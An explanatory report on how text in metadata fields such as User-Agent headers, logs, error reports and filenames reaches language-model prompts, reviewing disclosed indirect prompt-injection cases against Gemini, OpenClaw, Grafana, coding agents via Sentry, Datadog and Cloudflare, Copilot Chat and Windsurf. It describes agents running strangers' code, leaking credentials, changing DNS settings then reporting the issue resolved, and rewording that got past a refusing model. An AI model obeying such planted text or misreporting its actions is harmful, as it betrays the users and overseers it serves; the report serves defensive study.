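# How metadata fields carry instructions into language model prompts

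## What are metadata fields, and how do they end up in a model's prompt?

A metadata field holds information that describes or accompanies a record or file, such as a document's name, the camera model stored in a photograph, or the line in a web request that identifies the visitor's browser. Computer systems have collected these fields for decades, mostly for sorting, counting and troubleshooting, and people seldom read them closely. Software built on large language models now often copies them into the model's prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives for one response: its instructions, the user's message and any data the software has looked up. The model generates its response by continuing that text.

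Many of these fields can be set by someone with no authority over the system that later reads them. For example, a visitor's software supplies the line that identifies the browser, and whoever sends a file chooses its name. If the text in such a field reads like an instruction, a model may act on it, even though neither the developer nor the user wrote it.

### One sequence of tokens

The weakness starts with how a model receives its input. Software splits the whole prompt into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and turns each one into a number. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far: P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. Each x stands for the token at one position, and nothing in the expression records who wrote it or whether it came from the developer's instructions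 or from one row of a log.

Chat systems put markers between the developer's instructions and the user's message, and developers train models to give the instructions more weight. This training makes a model more likely to respect the markers, but the rest of the sequence can still influence the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes such training as an attempt to overlay the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not distinguish them.

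Databases can enforce a boundary between commands and data, but language models have no equivalent mechanism. In a parameterised query, a program gives the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the value separately. The database parses the command without the value, so the value cannot alter the command, whatever characters it contains.

Prompt injection exploits this missing boundary. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) defines it as the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one prompt, and traces its discovery to the security company Preamble, which reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison named it later that year. At first, the attacker was the user, typing into a chatbot to get around its rules.

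In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) defined indirect prompt injection as placing instructions in data that a model will later read, so that the model follows them even though the attacker never had access to it. They listed several ways to deliver the instructions, including leaving them on a public web page for a search to find, sending them in an email that an assistant will process, and tricking a user into pasting them. They argued that, for a model that retrieves data, processing untrusted text is like running a stranger's program.

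Metadata fields can be used in both of the first two methods. A filename can sit in an archive until a search finds it, whereas the text of a web request enters the log at once. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a study of model-based assistants for security teams, consider it important that servers log probes by design, so someone who probes a server doesn't have to hope that the right user retrieves the text, as someone who plants it on a web page does.

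### The route of one browser identifier

The string `Mozilla/4.08 [en] (Win98; I ;Nav)` identifies an old Netscape browser running on Windows 98. It is harmless, but any other text in its place would take the same path from a visitor's computer to a model's prompt.

**The request.** When a browser asks for a page, it sends the string in a header called User-Agent. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard that defines what web requests mean, specifies that the string should contain product names and versions, with optional comments. Servers use it to trace compatibility problems, work around the limits of particular browsers and count visitors. The standard also forbids advertising in the field. Clients can break these rules, and a server has no general way to check that the string is true. At this step, though, the string clearly comes from the visitor, since it has just arrived over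 the visitor's connection.

The web server then writes a line to its access log. In the "combined" format that Apache's *Log Files* documents, each line contains information from several sources. The server supplies the time, the status code and the number of bytes it sent. It takes the network address from the connection, and copies the request line, the referrer (the page the visitor reports having come from) and the User-Agent string from the client. The line also has a field for the username, which the manual tells administrators not to trust when the status code is 401, because the visitor has not yet proved who they are. No column records the source of each item, but someone who knows the format can work it out from the item's position.

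Large organisations usually forward their logs to a central store that they can search. Google Cloud's *Package google.logging.type*, a reference for the records in one such store, lists the user agent, the referrer and the client's address as separate named fields. All are plain strings, so the store does not distinguish text that a client chose from an address that the server observed, but a program can tell them apart by their field names. A query returns each value with its field name, so a program can still tell them apart in the results.

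**The prompt template.** A template is a piece of text with gaps, which software fills before it calls the model. In the plainest version that Pandey and Bhujang tested, software flattens each record into pairs of names and values and joins them to the user's message, beneath a system prompt that does no more than assign the model a role. The old browser's visit might then look like this:

`remote_ip=127.0.0.1 status=200 user_agent=Mozilla/4.08 [en] (Win98; I ;Nav)`

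The prompt no longer records who wrote the text. The name `user_agent` is still present, but it is now ordinary text like the value beside it, and the model has to infer where the value ends. The whole line also sits in the user's message, which normally holds requests from the person using the software.

Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of data and which steps it has passed through. Little of it was kept at any point along the route, and the log never had a column for it. Until the template ran, a program could still reconstruct it with a short list of field names. After that, anyone trying to identify which words came from a stranger had to infer it from the text itself.

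Text reaches the model the same way in commercial products. When an engineer selects an entry in Google's log viewer and asks for an explanation, the logging service sends the entry's text to the Gemini model with a prompt to summarise it, according to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*. Sending only that entry keeps the rest of the customer's data out of the summary, but does not limit who could have written the entry.

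Filenames enter the prompt through a similar template. By default, LlamaIndex, a widely used framework for connecting documents to models, puts every item of a document's metadata into the text for the model, according to its *Defining and Customizing Documents*. Each item appears on its own line above the document's content, as a name, a colon and a value. The same text goes into the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the document for searching. Developers can exclude an item, and the manual uses the filename as its example of something that may help a search but that the model need not read. Developers who have never considered filenames will send them to the model by default.

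### Older flaws in the same fields

Stored text caused trouble of this kind long before language models. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker submits text that a website saves and later places in a page without making it safe, and the next visitor's browser runs the text as a program. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9816* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in WP Statistics, a visitor-counting add-on for WordPress sites. Someone without an account could send a script in the User-Agent header, and the script ran whenever anyone opened the affected page. The following May, Wordfence's *SlimStat Analytics <= 5.4.11* (2026) described the same kind of flaw in a rival add-on, though there it depended on an optional display setting. Both notices rate the severity at 7.2 out of 10 and attribute the flaw to software that neither cleaned the text on arrival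 nor escaped it on display.

Log injection is a related technique in which someone writes text into a log to mislead a person or program reading it. Apache warns administrators that its logs may contain unescaped text from clients, including control characters, which affect how a terminal or program handles text instead of appearing as letters. For example, a misplaced line break can make one entry look like two.

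These flaws match the modern problem almost exactly in who writes the text and how it reaches its target. A stranger fills in a field that developers regard as a description, the system stores it, and a reader with more privileges opens it later. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, an article by the consultancy LevelBlue on assistants that read security logs, groups prompt injection with SQL injection and buffer overflows, older attacks that also get data treated as instructions.

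David C accepts the resemblance but thinks it is dangerous because it suggests the wrong remedy. Escaping works against cross-site scripting because browsers follow a published grammar in which only a small set of characters can begin a piece of code, and software can replace each of them with a harmless equivalent. English has no such set, and any sentence might work as an instruction. Rehberger similarly notes that developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection but none for prompt injection. In the two WordPress cases, developers were still leaving this field unescaped in 2025 and 2026, even though the complete fix had been common knowledge for many years.

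### Agents, tool calls and MCP

A misled model can do only what its software allows. A model that only writes summaries can produce a false one, and Pandey and Bhujang point out that a wrong verdict on a security alert can delay the response to a break-in. A model that acts through tools, called an agent, can do more, such as run commands, query databases or send email.

A model uses tools in a loop. The software lists the available tools in the prompt, with a description of each. The model requests an action by generating a tool call, which includes arguments such as the text of a database query or the address and body of an email. Ordinary code outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another call.

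In this loop, the developer may no longer choose which records reach the prompt, as they did in the log summariser. An agent investigating a fault may decide to search the logs, open an error report and list a folder. Each result adds its own fields to the prompt, and the developer may never have seen a list of them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools, has made such connections much easier to build. A company writes one MCP server for its calendar or database, and any compatible application can then use it. Developers now download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). When a company connects its customer database to a chatbot, it also connects every form entry in that database,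 including text that strangers typed years before the chatbot was added.

### Who can write which field

The table lists the main fields with their writers and readers. It uses "metadata" broadly. For example, a form entry is the main content of a form, but it becomes incidental text when an agent reads it as one column of a customer record.

| Field | Who can write it | Access that takes | Where it ends up | AI features that read it |
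|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrer | The visitor's software; indirectly, the owner of the linking page | None | Access logs, analytics databases | Log summarisers, traffic-report assistants |
| User agent | The visitor's software | None | Access logs, analytics databases | Log summarisers, security assistants |
| Filename | Whoever names a file before sending or sharing it | An address or upload page; for a shared project, permission to contribute | File systems, attachment records, document indexes | Document search and question-answering, coding agents |
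| EXIF tag (camera data inside an image file) | The camera, then anyone who edits the file | A way to submit an image | The image file, sometimes also a photo database | Cataloguing and captioning tools that extract the tags as text |
| Log line | Anyone whose input a program logs | None, or an ordinary account | Server logs, cloud log stores, security databases | Debugging agents, security assistants |
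| Form label | The creator of the form | Control of the page or form | The page's code, the form's settings | Browser agents that fill in forms, tools that summarise replies |
| Form entry | Whoever fills in the form | None if the form is public, otherwise an invitation | Customer databases, ticket systems, spreadsheets | Sales, support and triage agents |

Some of these rows need qualifying. Either the visitor or the owner of another site can write the text of a referrer, because an honest visitor's browser may report an address that the other site's owner composed. Browsers may shorten that address to the bare domain, as *HTTP Semantics* permits, which removes most of the owner's text. A model given only a photograph's pixels doesn't receive its EXIF tags unless a program extracts them and adds them to the prompt.

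The widest range of people can write to log lines. A failed sign-in usually records the account name entered, so, as LevelBlue notes, even people without an account can write to that log. *LogJack* (2026), a set of tests for debugging agents, starts from the observation that an error message typically repeats the input that caused the error. Any user who can make an application fail can therefore add text to its log.

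Writers can be roughly ranked by privilege. An anonymous visitor ranks lowest, and can request pages, fill in public forms and make failed sign-in attempts. An invited outsider, such as a customer with an account or a job applicant with a link for uploading a CV, has permission for one limited purpose. A project contributor can add files to shared work or influence the output of its automated builds. A site owner controls whole pages, including form labels. The tool operator, the person or company running a service that an agent calls, ranks highest. The operator writes the tool's description, which the model may read every time it runs, and everything the tool returns.

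The order describes power over text, but who counts as an outsider depends on whose model is reading it. A site owner has full authority over the site but none over a visitor's browser agent, so a form label on the site is an outsider's text to the visitor.

An individual writer at the top of the scale, such as a hostile tool operator, is more dangerous than one at the bottom because they have more room to write and can change the text at any time. But the lowest ranks matter most here because anonymous visitors need no credentials, they number in the millions, and an organisation usually cannot identify them or withdraw their access. They also gain the most when a model starts reading the logs. Before that, they could do little through a User-Agent string except be counted or exploit a display bug that the developers could fix, while a tool operator could already return false data or mishandle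 whatever an agent sent.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its authority for the wrong person. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the term, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to overwrite that file, but the compiler was, and the billing information was lost.

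A confused deputy is a privileged program misled into using its authority for someone else. The compiler had its own permission and that of the user who ran it, but it could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With one token for the statistics file and another from the user for the debugging output, the compiler could not have mixed up the two permissions.

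Hardy also asked when the compiler had become faulty. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became faulty when the company gave the compiler extra permission, and finding the fault would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, copying a visitor's string into an access log was sound practice while an engineer read the log, but some of the readers are now language models with permissions of their own.

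An agent reading a log acts for the engineer who asked the question, with the engineer's permissions or the company's, but part of its prompt comes from strangers. It differs from the compiler, which had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model generates a tool call from the entire prompt at once, and no particular line of code corresponds to acting for the engineer or the visitor. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should limit the damage instead of relying on a fix.

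One rule David C recommends, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent that has read a User-Agent string in a log should have only the powers of an anonymous visitor, who can do little more than request a page. *LogJack* tests agents that read logs and can run commands on cloud systems, though it acknowledges that many agents in real use have narrower tools. An agent that followed the rule strictly could explain a fault but not repair it, which is a loss to people who want repairs. The rule also assumes that the software knows whose text the model is processing, but in the plain template that information is lost before the model receives its first token.

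## What has been shown with web requests, logs and error reports?

Between December 2024 and August 2026, security companies reported a series of cases in which a stranger's text reached a model's prompt through a web request, a log or an error report. The results come from researchers' tests, many of them on systems the researchers had set up themselves. The damage depended mostly on what the model could do. Some models could only write a summary, while others could run commands or change a company's internet settings.

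### Log summaries with a stranger's text in them

The earliest case follows almost the same route as the old Netscape string. Gemini Cloud Assist is an assistant in Google Cloud that can explain log entries. Tenable, a company that sells tools for finding security weaknesses, set up a mock victim with a small program on Google Cloud that anyone on the internet could reach. Tenable then sent the program a request with instructions in the User-Agent header, and Google's logging service stored the header with the rest of the request. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that when the mock victim asked Gemini about the entry, the summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link, which leads to a page that imitates a real one to collect passwords.

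The sender needed no account. Tenable names ten Google Cloud services, including load balancers and file storage, through which a public-facing system could receive such a header. The victim only had to press the button that explains a log entry or ask a question that made Gemini search the logs. Tenable's formal advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, gives the example of asking which program ran most recently. When a user asks a question like this, the software chooses which log entries to use. The instructions were also easy to miss because the interface hid most of the prompt until the user expanded it.

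Tenable also described a worse outcome that it did not demonstrate. Gemini had permission to query a customer's inventory of cloud resources, and Tenable wrote that it "should be possible" for planted text to make Gemini look for badly configured permissions and put what it found into a link. Tenable demonstrated only a phishing link in a summary, and its advisory rates the flaw as medium.

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a bounty in February and said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Log summaries now show links as plain text with the web address written out next to the linked phrase, so users can see where a link leads and can't open it with a single click.

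This change affects only the display. A visitor still writes the header, the logging service still stores it, and the assistant still needs the entry's text to explain it. If Gemini follows an instruction in that text, the summary can still contain a false statement, or an address that a trusting user copies into a browser. Gemini also still has permission to query cloud resources, though the change makes links less effective for leaking the results.

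A summary can mislead by misstating facts as well as by including links. In the late summer of 2025, SpiderLabs, a research team long known as Trustwave SpiderLabs and now part of LevelBlue, ran three tests of whether planted text could change the facts in a summary. The team used a different model for each test and told it that it was helping security analysts. The article does not name the models.

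In the web server test, SpiderLabs put the text in the User-Agent header, and the model's summary gave a false network address for the visitor. The same thing happened when SpiderLabs moved the text to the URL of the requested page, which anyone can type into a browser. The next test used the account name in a failed sign-in to SSH, a service for controlling computers remotely, and the summary again gave the wrong network address. The last test used the account name and domain in a Windows record of a failed sign-in. The model's output named a computer called "PAYROLL" as the source of the attempt and included advice to review the false address for known malicious activity.

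All of these records still contained the correct address. The server had taken it from the connection, so it was one of the few items in the entry that the visitor couldn't simply make up. Text in a field that anyone can write to changed how the model reported the more trustworthy address field. An analyst who read only the summary would have looked in the wrong place, and the address column in the original log would have shown no sign of a problem.

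LevelBlue prints only one response for each entry, so the tests show that a model can do this but not how often. *LogJack* and similar test sets address that question for agents. The models' instructions contained no warning about hostile text, and SpiderLabs built the set-up itself instead of testing a commercial security product. It suggests that a real attacker would go on to misuse any tools the model had, but it did not try that.

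SpiderLabs had read that Windows limits account names to 20 characters, but found that the log recorded 120 characters in each of the two fields. It reported this to Microsoft in case it was an oversight. Microsoft replied that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing, and no fix resulted. That decision is defensible because a log ought to record what someone actually typed. The extra length matters mainly because a language model may now read the log.

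### OpenClaw: text that arrived but did not work

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can read a user's messages, use cloud accounts and run commands on a computer. Early in 2026, Eye Security, a European security company, installed it on a spare machine and asked it for help with problems in its own installation. The agent read its logs to find the causes. Eye Security's staff found thousands of warnings in the same logs, some containing User-Agent values from outside clients.

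Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) traces those values to how OpenClaw handled WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages. When a connection closed before the client had finished connecting, OpenClaw logged its User-Agent header and its Origin header, which names the website that opened the connection. OpenClaw didn't clean these headers and barely limited their length. Eye Security could send almost 14,800 characters, roughly 2,500 words of English, without a password.

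Eye Security showed that its text reached the log intact and that the agent read it when a user asked for help with debugging. The attack failed at that point, as the agent warned the user about a possible prompt injection, made no outside connections and took no other action on the text. Kerkhofs (2026) also states in a shorter account of the work, *Log poisoning in AI agents*, that the team could not execute commands this way.

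The rest of Eye Security's account is inference. It thinks it reasonable to assume that a determined attacker with that much space could eventually write something more convincing, and it lists possible results such as bad troubleshooting advice, leaked data and misuse of connected accounts. It also cites data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, suggesting that more than 10,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable online. That figure counts places where a stranger could have written to a log, not agents that read their logs or would have obeyed the instructions. Cyberwarzone's later coverage said the agent would follow the planted instructions, but Eye Security could not reliably make that happen.

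GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), a copy of the advisory, scores the flaw at only 3.1 out of 10 because an attack is difficult and needs the user to do something. It classifies the flaw as improper cleaning of log output, a category that does not mention models. The WordPress display bugs that began with the same header scored 7.2. The low score fits what Eye Security found, but it also depends on the assumption that no confidential data is lost. For an agent with access to someone's email, that assumption holds only as long as the agent does not act on what it reads.

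OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, before Eye Security published its findings on 17 February. Cyberwarzone and PointGuard AI both report that the new version cleans and truncates header values before logging them. Cyberwarzone adds that the new version treats logs as untrusted input when a model helps with the work. In the advisory, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk*, the maintainers say the impact is limited for anyone who doesn't feed logs to a model. Eye Security recommended going further and designing agents so that they do not read raw logs containing strangers' text, though owners who did that would lose the help that Eye Security was using when it found the flaw.

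### GrafanaGhost and the dispute over user action

Grafana is a widely used program for viewing company data, such as server performance, financial figures and customer records, in one place, and it includes an AI assistant. In April 2026, Noma Security published an attack on the assistant called GrafanaGhost. Noma and Grafana Labs, the company behind the program, gave incompatible accounts of what a victim had to do for the attack to work.

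In CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, Noma describes an attack by an outsider with no login. The attacker writes a web address containing extra text, which ends up in Grafana's entry logs, where the AI assistant processes it. The assistant then tries to display an image from the attacker's server. Its request for the image carries the victim's data in the address, so the data has already left by the time the server answers.

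Grafana already had several defences against this, including a check on where images come from and a model trained to refuse such instructions. Noma says it found a weakness in each. The model refused Noma's first attempts, and the researchers had to study its behaviour before they found wording that worked.

Noma says the attack ran entirely in the background, with no user interaction. Joe McManus, the chief information security officer at Grafana Labs, denies that. He says a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had pointed them out. In SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, he adds that there was "no reasonable way to trigger an exploit", though the report did reveal a flaw in how the program displays images, which Grafana quickly patched. The company says it has no evidence that anyone used the attack and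 that no data leaked from its cloud service. According to a summary on daily.dev, Noma answered that the attack took fewer than two steps and that users saw no warning.

Part of this disagreement is about what "no user interaction" means. As SecurityWeek describes Noma's findings, the attack starts when a user interacts with a log entry, so the phrase seems to mean that nobody has to click a bad link or approve anything. The Gemini case would nearly meet that standard too. The two companies' accounts also conflict on whether the assistant displayed a warning and needed repeated orders to continue, though they may have tested different configurations. An independent tester could settle this by asking the unpatched version an ordinary question about logs and recording the screen.

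Bradley Smith, deputy chief information security officer at the security company BeyondTrust, told SecurityWeek that leaking data through displayed images is a well-known technique, but that it was less clear how well it would work on a carefully configured copy of Grafana. That would depend on whether the AI features were on and whether the network allowed outgoing requests to unknown servers. This is probably the safest reading for now. OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, instead treats the flaw as having directly caused data to leak, although Noma showed how data could be taken and Grafana denies that anyone took any.

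### Agentjacking: false error reports to coding agents

Malicious instructions can do more harm when a coding agent reads them, because coding agents can usually run programs on the developer's computer. Sentry is a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a report, which developers later read to find the bug. The page needs a key to send the report, which Sentry calls a DSN. The key only permits sending, and it has to be in the page's public code so that visitors' browsers can use it. Anyone who reads the code can therefore send Sentry a false report and write its error message and most of its other details.

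Sentry also runs an MCP server that passes these reports to coding agents. In June 2026, Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, showed that a false report could make an agent run a stranger's code, a technique it called "Agentjacking". When a developer asked the agent to fix the open errors in Sentry, the agent fetched the false report, which contained text made to look like Sentry's own repair advice. The agent then downloaded a program that Tenet controlled and ran it with the permissions the developer had given the agent for other work. Sentry's MCP server only passed on the report and didn't run any of the code.

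According to the blog article *Agentjacking* (2026), Tenet's program was a harmless test package that checked which credentials and settings it could reach on the machine and reported back. A malicious program in the same position could have taken passwords for cloud services and keys to private code. Researchers Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), say the flaw is in how the two systems connect, because Sentry accepts anything from anyone with the key and its MCP server returns that data to agents "as trusted system output".

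Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the company's own post of 9 June, reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on false errors in controlled testing. "Exposed" means that an organisation's public keys would accept a false report. The attack also requires that the organisation uses a coding agent, that the agent can read Sentry, and that it can run commands without asking. The count doesn't take these three conditions into account, so the share of the 2,388 organisations that meet them is unknown.

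Other outlets changed what the smaller number counts when they repeated it. In Tenet's post, it counts agents, with confirmed cases at organisations from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports AI assistants at more than 100 organisations worldwide, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Tenet tested in more than 100 enterprise environments. These claims differ because one company can run many agents.

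The widely quoted success rate of 85% has a similar problem, because accounts differ on what it covers. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives it as the rate against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and mentions the 100-odd agents separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* applies it to several popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The blog article *Agentjacking* takes it as the share of attempts that succeeded across more than 100 running copies of those three. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts, and the rate is a share of those attempts, not of the exposed organisations.

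The result is serious even though the denominator is vague. In Tenet's tests, the agents ran the program even when their instructions told them, at some length, to ignore untrusted data. In the OpenClaw test, the agent spotted the planted text, but the two tests are hard to compare because the models, wording and tasks all differed. One plausible reason for the different results is that an error report is supposed to lead to a repair, so advice about a repair looks normal there, whereas a browser identifier does not normally contain advice.

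Tenet told Sentry about the flaw on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests. As of mid-June, this account of Sentry's position came only from Tenet, according to the blog article.

Sentry's position has some merit. The service is meant to accept reports from unknown browsers, and it has no general way to tell a real crash from an invented one. Requiring a secret key would block real reports as well as false ones. But its refusal covers only who may send a report. Sentry can still tell which parts of a report came from outside and which it wrote itself, and its MCP server could pass that information to the agent, though the agent might not use it well.

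Tenet's claim that the attack is invisible to every security control is too strong, because its own free protective settings for Cursor and Claude Code limit the attack. Tenet reasons that the developer's own agent has permission to take each step, which may be a fair argument about tools that look for known malicious files or unauthorised logins. Forkast explains that the settings block network connections to unapproved destinations, which stops both the download and the outgoing report, and require approval before the agent runs a command. They also restrict access to stored credentials. The false report still reaches the agent, but the agent can do less in response. Tenet launched publicly the same month with a business protecting companies from rogue agents, so it had a commercial interest in concluding that existing products were not enough.

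### Ghostjacking: requests that a firewall had already blocked

In August 2026 Tenet presented a follow-up, "Ghostjacking", at the DEF CON security conference. One example involved Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for its customers. Cloudflare's firewall keeps a word-for-word record of the suspicious requests it blocks. Tenet put instructions in such a request, and the firewall blocked it but saved the instructions in a log.

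When an analyst later asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent read the instructions and changed the company's DNS settings to point to the attacker. These settings are public records that tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain. The agent then told the analyst that it had resolved the issue. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports Tenet's claim that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. The text got into the log because the firewall blocked the request, which is a strong example of Pandey and Bhujang's observation that servers record probes by design.

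Datadog, a monitoring service, had a weakness much like Sentry's. Its customers often leave a key in public web code, and Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys. With one of these keys, the researchers could plant a false alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to look for errors, it ran the researchers' command and gave away cloud credentials.

The new attack through Sentry added an intermediate model, Sentry's own AI agent Seer, which studies errors and suggests causes. Seer read the false report and presented the attacker's proposed repair as its own conclusion. A second agent, Cursor in SC Media's example, accepted that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. In terms of provenance, this is worse than the original attack, because a program that treated all visitor-written text as untrusted could still have accepted Seer's advice, which really did come from Sentry's own software.

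Some of the coverage again claimed more than the evidence supports. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. Its supporting figures are that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the relevant logs and has permission to act on the company's domain or machines, and the customer figures don't measure how many companies do.

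Tenet reported the findings to all three vendors in June. SC Media describes the problem as a result of design, with no single bug to patch. Tenet's main advice to customers is to deny agents outgoing network access by default and to have a person approve each command. For the Cloudflare attack, approval looks more useful than a network block, since the agent changes DNS settings through a legitimate connection. The approval request also has to show the analyst what will change, because someone who sees only a request to "resolve the firewall issue" may well approve it.

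### The Referer header

None of these disclosures used the HTTP Referer header, which carries information about where a visitor came from. LevelBlue's sample web log has a column for it, but the column is empty and the planted text is in the User-Agent column beside it. The most similar public case involves OpenClaw's Origin header, which carries similar information, and in that case the agent did not obey.

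This doesn't rule out a published case elsewhere, and it is poor evidence that the Referer header is safe. Like the User-Agent string, the header comes from the visitor's software, and Apache's combined log format records both. A researcher who wants to show that logs can carry instructions needs only one field, and User-Agent is the familiar choice. Unlike User-Agent, the Referer header might carry text written by the owner of a linking page. This is worth testing because the text would arrive from the network addresses of many unrelated visitors, so blocking a sender's address wouldn't stop it.

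### What the fixes changed

The vendors' repairs for these cases changed either the text that goes into the model or how the software displays its output. Tenet offered limits on what the model can do, as optional settings and advice for customers.

| Case | Change | Where it acts | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Links in log summaries appear as plain text | Output | The header still reaches the model |
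| GrafanaGhost | Repair to the display of images | Output | Outsiders' text can still reach the logs |
| OpenClaw | Headers cleaned and shortened before logging | Input | A short passage of ordinary English |
| Agentjacking, Sentry's response | Filter for one test string | Input | Anyone with the public key can send other text |
| Agentjacking, Tenet's settings | Network limits, approval of commands, less access to credentials | Model's powers | False reports still reach the agent |
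| SpiderLabs log tests | None | None | The whole route |

Output fixes work well for harms that depend on how the output is displayed. Software that refuses to fetch an outside image cannot leak data through that image, whatever the model has read. But Google's change to links would not have helped in the SpiderLabs tests, where the harmful output was a plausible network address in a plain sentence, because display rules cannot detect that an address is wrong. A program could avoid the error by copying the address directly from its column in the log and having the model write only the commentary.

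OpenClaw's input fix is stronger than Sentry's because it applies to every header value on that path, while Sentry's filter looks for a string that Tenet happened to use. OpenClaw's fix also shortens the values, which removes most of the 14,800 characters that concerned Eye Security. But SpiderLabs got its results with about a sentence of text, and cleaning a header removes awkward characters without removing the meaning of the words. Sentry could not shorten its reports as much, because developers need the details of a crash.

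Of the changes discussed here, only limits on a model's powers would help after it has been fooled, and they fit David C's advice to design for a confusable deputy. Google did something similar for a different flaw that Tenable found, in which Gemini's browsing tool could send a user's saved information to an outside server. Google now prevents data from leaving that way. These limits are more of a hindrance for coding agents. Developers connect them to Sentry to find and repair faults, often by downloading packages and running commands, and each approval a developer has to give uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. A log summariser has few powers to remove, and removing them will not help if its summary is false, because an analyst acts on the summary itself.

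## What has been shown with filenames and with metadata inside images and documents?

A filename has to travel with its file, unlike the header of a web request. The clearest cases involve coding assistants, because programmers often copy other people's projects onto their own computers and then ask an assistant about them. Researchers have shown that file or folder names could steer three of these assistants, and the companies that make them disagreed about whether this was a flaw. The evidence on metadata inside images and documents is much weaker.

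### Why coding assistants read filenames first

VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents*, a guide to the assistants in Microsoft's code editor, explains that a model can reason only over what its current context includes. If a developer asks where a program checks passwords, the assistant first has to find out which files exist. It can do that by listing the directory. Names like "login" and "tests" suggest which files to open and take up far less room in the context than the files themselves.

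Products add the listing at different times. According to VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace*, agents can collect the folder structure and filenames as they work. An open-source prompt template published on Glama inserts a snapshot of the project's files at the start of the conversation. Roo Code, another coding assistant, listed up to 200 files in the prompt for every new task, according to a GitHub discussion called *Significantly reduce token use and LLM confusion*. The developer who started the discussion objected to adding about 5 kilobytes of text each time, and thought the list was worse than useless for large projects.

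A file listing at the start of the conversation shows the model every filename before anyone opens a file, even if most are irrelevant to the user's question. VS Code sends the system message, the user's message and tool results as separate items, but GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* confirms that the server then combines them into a single text for the model.

### Copilot Chat and Windsurf

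Tenable, which also found the Gemini log flaw, tested two assistants in 2025. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* covers version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for VS Code, running in agent mode with the model Claude Sonnet 4. The project contained a file with an instruction in its name. VS Code escaped the name, marking special characters so they could not be misread as code, but the words still reached the model.

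A filename has room for only a sentence or so, so in its test Tenable used one to direct Copilot Chat to longer instructions inside the file. Any message from the user, even a simple greeting, was enough to set this off. Copilot Chat then ran a script from the project that sent the contents of a harmless system file to an outside website.

Tenable says that the method did not work on every attempt, but gives no success rate. The user also had to approve some of the actions. Tenable considers approval a weak safeguard because people using an agent may approve requests quickly without fully understanding them, and many real projects need a set-up script. This is plausible, but Tenable did not test it on users.

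An attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in assistant, required less from the user. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a test of version 1.10.7 with Windsurf's own SWE-1 model. The user, who had already trusted the folder, asked for help getting started with the project. The filename led the assistant to the instructions in the file, and the assistant then sent information to an outside site through its tool for reading web pages. That tool needed no approval, so the assistant leaked the information without interrupting the user.

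In September 2025 Windsurf told Tenable that it was still considering a solution and believed that some existing protections helped. Tenable replied the same day that Windsurf could require approval for the web-reading tool. Windsurf had not released a fix when Tenable published the advisory on 14 October. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-36730, with a severity of 4.6 out of 10.

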